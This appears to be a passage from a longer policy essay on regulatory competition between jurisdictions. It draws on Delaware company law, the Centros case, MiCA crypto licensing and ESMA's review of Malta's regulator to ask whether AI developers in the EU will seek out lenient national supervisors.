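The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between local governments could serve people well. Families would move to the town whose taxes and services suited them, so towns would have to offer what people wanted. Tiebout assumed that one town's policies don't affect people in other towns. That assumption fails for AI products. The company behind the companion chatbot chooses state A, but many of the people who may become dependent on the app live in state B and have no vote in A.

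American lawyers have had a similar debate about Delaware. A US company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two thirds of the largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which gets a large part of its revenue from them. William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, wrote in 1974 that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company registered in a state that let managers cheat them, which would give managers a reason to choose a state with good law.

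Scholars still disagree about who was right, but Delaware clearly responds to the threat of companies leaving. In March 2025, after Tesla had moved its registration to Texas and other companies had left or threatened to, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

Winter's reply depends on investors being able to judge the law and pay less for shares in companies governed by a bad one. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn thought that buyers of regulated products usually can't make such judgments, because governments set quality standards mainly where buyers can't assess quality themselves. Suppose one country relaxes its standard and others must admit its products. Its exporters save money, while much of the harm occurs abroad. Foreign buyers can't tell the worse products from the better ones, so they don't demand a lower price. Producers in strict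 countries lose sales, and their governments come under pressure to relax their own standards. Competition between governments therefore brings back the market failure that regulation was meant to correct.

Brands, reviews and lawsuits can weaken this effect. An employer choosing a tool to rank job applicants can hire an expert to test it, and has reason to, since applicants may sue for discrimination. A chatbot subscriber will find the product much harder to judge, because an app designed to create dependence may seem pleasant to talk to. Job applicants don't choose the tool that ranks them, since the employer does that for them.

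David Vogel described the opposite effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cleaner cars because they wanted to sell there. Other states could then adopt the Californian limits at little extra cost to the industry. Anu Bradford extended the argument to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She thinks a jurisdiction can spread its standards if it has a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something companies can't move elsewhere, such as sales to local consumers, and making one version of the product must be cheaper than making several.

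Sinn and Vogel can both be right, because Vogel's California had the legal power to keep dirty cars off its market, whereas Sinn's strict country must let the product in. Software fits Bradford's last condition less well than cars do, since a developer can switch a feature on or off for one country at little cost. After Italy's action against ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI asked only Italian users to confirm their age.

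### When moving pays

A simple calculation shows why the host state's powers matter to a company's choice. Suppose the chatbot company is established in B and is considering a move to A. If A's rules and officials governed everything it did, the company would save €6 million over five years in design changes, legal work and checks. Moving would cost €2 million. But A controls only part of those compliance costs. Call that share *m*, a number between 0 and 1:

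gain from moving = *m* × €6 million − €2 million

The gain is zero when *m* is one third, so moving is worthwhile only if A controls more than a third of the cost. The values of *m* below are invented, but their order follows from how the systems work.

| Legal situation | *m* | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Home state's rules, with no exceptions | 1.0 | €4 million |
| Home state's rules, but some host states order changes to the app | 0.6 | €1.6 million |
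| Common rules, with the home authority in the lead | 0.3 | −€0.2 million |
| Common rules that every state's authority can enforce | 0.1 | −€1.4 million |

An order from B lowers *m* because the company has to pay for the change wherever it is established. Common rules also lower *m* because the EU sets the requirement and A decides only how strictly to check compliance. For products that only the AI Office supervises, *m* is close to zero as far as the AI Act is concerned.

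The threshold is the cost of moving divided by the possible saving, so it differs between companies. A new company has to register somewhere anyway, so choosing A may cost it almost nothing extra, and even a small *m* can make A worthwhile. A very large company that could save €60 million for the same moving cost would gain if A controlled more than a thirtieth of its compliance costs. An established company of moderate size has the least reason to move.

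The calculation leaves out tax, wages and access to staff, which may be worth more than €6 million. It also leaves out revenue, which could rise if a quick decision in A let the company launch a year earlier, or fall if A's reputation for being lax put customers off. Finally, the calculation treats *m* as fixed, although other governments may use their powers more often once companies start gathering in A, and A may tighten its own rules after a scandal.

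### Businesses that moved only on paper

The clearest European evidence that companies choose lenient rules comes from company law, because a business could change its legal home without moving anything else. In the 1990s a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in Britain, although they intended to trade only in Denmark. Danish law required a new company to have 200,000 kroner (about €27,000) in capital, while British law required almost nothing. Denmark refused to register the company's Danish branch, but in 1999 the CJEU ruled that it had to.

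*Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2008), by Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner, found that people from other EU countries then set up many more British companies, mainly because of minimum capital requirements and setup costs at home. In 2008 Germany created a type of limited company that could start with one euro of capital, instead of the €25,000 required for an ordinary one.

Tax, language and talent can't explain this, since the owners, staff and customers stayed where they were. In the calculation's terms, *m* was close to 1 for the capital requirement, and moving cost very little. Germany also changed its law in response, as theories of regulatory competition predict. But this may not have been a race to the bottom, because Germany may have given up little of value. Minimum capital is a weak protection for creditors, since a company can spend the money soon after it opens.

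### Crypto licences as a test

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is a closer comparison for AI supervision. It gives the whole EU one set of rules but leaves licensing to national authorities. A company that runs a crypto exchange or stores customers' crypto-assets needs a licence from its home state, and that licence is a passport to the markets of all member states. Many companies that already had customers could continue without a licence during a transitional period. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026) makes clear that, since 1 July 2026, any provider serving EU clients without a licence has been breaking EU law.

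A host authority that suspects irregularities must first notify the home authority and ESMA, and can act itself only if the home state's measures prove inadequate. Hundreds of companies had about 18 months to choose the authority that would license and supervise them.

In April 2025 ESMA began to review how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one unnamed crypto firm. *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025) reports the three ratings that ESMA published in July. The MFSA fully met expectations on expertise and staffing, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on authorisation. It had granted the licence while "several material issues remained unresolved", including questions about the firm's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance and computer systems. The firm also had earlier enforcement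 cases that it had not fully dealt with and others that were still pending.

The reviewers asked why the MFSA had not made the company fix the main problems before licensing it. The authority had the most influence then, because the company could not use its passport without a licence. A lack of qualified staff can't be the explanation, given the top rating for resources. The review is good evidence that the decision was hasty, but it covered only one licence and did not compare Malta with other states, so it does little to show that Malta was the most lenient country in the EU.

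The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and said it supported "Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction" for digital assets. Christopher Buttigieg, its head of supervision, gave a more substantial defence in an interview with BusinessNow.mt. He said that when Malta introduced its own crypto licences, it started with more than 180 registered companies and licensed only 13, which is evidence that the authority does not accept everyone. He also said that the government had wanted "another pillar of the economy" in 2017, and that the MFSA persuaded it to regulate crypto companies as well as attract them. He expected Malta to be stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision" once the MFSA had carried out ESMA's recommendations. An authority that counts new companies as a success has a reason to approve them quickly, even if its staff are competent and honest.

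### What France, Austria and Italy want

Two months after the review, the French, Austrian and Italian securities regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) called for changes to MiCA. Their *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework* accepts that serving Europe from one member state is legitimate, but warns that this "risks fuelling regulatory and supervisory competition". Austria's FMA said that having ESMA supervise the major providers was the only way to avoid "opportunistic choices between countries".

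The three authorities made four proposals:

- ESMA should license, supervise and punish the major providers.
- Brokers in the EU should send customers' orders only to trading platforms that follow MiCA or equivalent rules.
- Every applicant should pass an independent cybersecurity audit before it gets a licence, and repeat the audit regularly.
- ESMA should possibly handle the paperwork for new crypto-assets that companies offer to the public.

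Only the first would remove a company's choice of supervisor. The second deals with EU brokers that pass orders to an exchange outside the Union, where customers may lose MiCA's protections whichever member state licensed the broker. The third resembles state B's wish for an outside audit of the ranking tool. A 2019 French law had allowed the French regulator, the AMF, to demand an outside audit, but the Commission considered that MiCA did not allow authorities to require cybersecurity certification from applicants. The common EU rule therefore limited a strict authority even though no lenient state was involved.

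The paper refers to "significant differences" between countries but names no lenient authority and no company that shopped for one. Its authors also have their own interests, because Paris, Vienna and Milan compete with Valletta for financial companies, and ESMA has its headquarters in Paris. In September 2025 the AMF's president told Reuters that France might refuse to accept some passports, though she called that legally complex.

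### Whether the licence counts fit the charge

Small states with a reputation for being welcoming don't have the most licences, as they would if companies simply went to the most lenient authorities. The licence numbers in the table come from KPMG (2026), which counted them in June. The last column shows each home state's share of the 4,592 "links", in which a provider declares that it will serve a particular host state. Those figures come from Finance Magnates' *Germany Leads MiCA Register With 22% of CASP Entities*, which used a larger version of the register with 323 companies.

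| Home state | Licensed providers | Share of links to host states |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55 | 7.2% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 11.5% |
| France | 19 | 12.1% |
| Malta | 15 | 10.1% |
| Cyprus | 12 | 10.7% |

Germany has far more licences than any other country, but Coincub's *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026) finds that 23 of Germany's 55 providers are traditional banks and that the average German licence covers only six countries, compared with 25 for an Irish licence and 29 for a Cypriot one. The *Study* by LegalBison, a consultancy that helps companies get licences, finds a similar division, with traditional financial institutions in Germany and exchanges in Malta and Cyprus.

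The number of licences is a poor measure of whether companies seek out lenient regulators, because it includes companies that don't, such as a regional German bank that lets its customers buy bitcoin. The number of links, each between a company and a country it intends to serve, fits the accusation better. Malta and Cyprus have about 0.3% of the EU's population but a fifth of the links. But France has the largest share, and its regulator is one of the accusers. The links also don't show how many customers a company has in each country.

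The largest exchanges are spread across several countries. Unlock Blockchain lists Coinbase in Luxembourg, OKX and Gemini in Malta, and Kraken in Ireland. Coinbase announced in 2023 that Ireland would be its base under MiCA, but in 2025 it got its licence in Luxembourg and praised that country's blockchain laws. Coinbase may have been shopping for a more sympathetic regulator, but Kraken, a direct competitor, got its licence from the Irish authority that Coinbase had passed over.

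Malta also had advantages that have little to do with leniency. It adopted its own crypto law in 2018 and began licensing companies under it in 2020, and MiCA allowed a simplified procedure for companies that already had a national licence. English is an official language there, and foreign shareholders can reclaim most of the tax a Maltese company pays. KPMG says companies increasingly want a lasting base in the EU, not just the easiest licence, although it gives no data on their motives and sells advice to such companies.

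The figures show that exchanges cluster in certain states, but they can't show that leniency is the reason. Better evidence would be the share of applications each authority refused, how long it took to decide, and how many companies withdrew an application in one country and then succeeded in another. Even a few such cases could matter, because the ten largest platforms handle 90% of crypto trading, and a hasty licence for one of them could affect more people than dozens of licences for small firms.

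### The proposal to move supervision to ESMA

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA should supervise all crypto-asset service providers. Its reasons included more consistent application of the rules and less duplication between national authorities, according to a Council of the EU summary. The Council's *Cyprus Presidency's Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) records that by June a majority of governments wanted ESMA to supervise only significant providers. Many favoured the number of active users as a main criterion for significance but disagreed about whether to count the assets a provider holds for customers.

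Finance ministers agreed on the key elements of that position on 9 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), only the most significant cross-border providers would move to ESMA immediately. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, puts their number at ten to fifteen and notes that the national authorities, meeting as ESMA's board of supervisors, could pause most decisions by its new executive board. So the authorities that now compete for providers would keep some influence over how ESMA treats those providers.

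The European Central Bank backed the transfer to ESMA on 18 November, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed changes in both directions, among more than 1,900 amendments to the wider package (PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political negotiation*). Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council, so national authorities still supervise every provider for now.

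The change would cover only ten to fifteen companies, but these are the ones whose choice of home state affects the most people. For them, *m* would fall sharply. Smaller exchanges could still choose their supervisor, and new companies can do so most easily.

### Where AI companies settle

There is much less evidence about AI. Most of the largest American developers run their European business from Ireland, but many of them, or the companies they followed, went there for reasons other than lenient regulation. Google and Facebook had both chosen Dublin by 2008, eight years before the EU adopted the GDPR and 16 years before it adopted the AI Act. Ireland offered a low corporate tax rate, an English-speaking workforce and access to the single market. When OpenAI announced its Dublin office in 2023, thousands of people who had worked at technology companies already lived there. OpenAI publicly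 cited talent and support for innovation, but a company would give those reasons whether or not it also hoped for a lenient regulator.

The timing partly separates these motives. The lead-authority system for data protection began in 2018, so it can't have drawn Google to Ireland in 2003, but it may have influenced OpenAI's decision in 2024 to make its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. The large companies stayed after Ireland's fines rose in the early 2020s, but they may still have cared about supervision. Moving would have been expensive, and the European Data Protection Board, which had forced several of the increases, could have forced another lead authority to raise its fines too.

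Most European developers seem to start where their founders live or work. France is not an obvious choice for a company seeking a lenient regulator, but three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris, where they had studied and where American companies already ran AI laboratories.

Companies have been more open about avoiding EU rules altogether. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new AI model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of the regulatory environment there. Its complaint was about Europe as a whole, so moving from Dublin to Valletta would not have solved the problem. When common rules are the obstacle, a company gains more by delaying its European launch or lobbying in Brussels than by moving to another member state.

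### What governments have offered

No EU government is known to have advertised light supervision under the AI Act. The closest example is Malta, whose 2019 strategy called the country "the ultimate AI launchpad". But one of the main attractions in the strategy was a voluntary certification programme meant to help companies prove that their AI was trustworthy. Malta was trying to win business with a reputation for regulation, as it had tried to do with crypto. Outside the EU, Japan's government says openly that it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, but complying with Japanese rules doesn't give companies access to the EU market.

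Governments have tried to weaken the common rules instead. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models that other AI products are built on. They proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The Act still included binding rules for these models, although they were lighter than Parliament had wanted. This lobbying is what one would expect under maximum harmonisation, since governments that can't offer their companies a weaker national law can still push for weaker European rules.

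A government could also attract developers by deliberately understaffing its market surveillance authority, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from an ordinary lack of money. No AI authority has had much time to become known as lenient, since the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027.

The EU database of high-risk systems should then provide better evidence. It will show who develops each registered system and which developers claim an exemption for a listed system. If developers of similar recruitment tools claimed exemptions much more often in one country, and had moved their legal establishment there while their engineers stayed elsewhere, tax, language and talent would not explain the pattern well.
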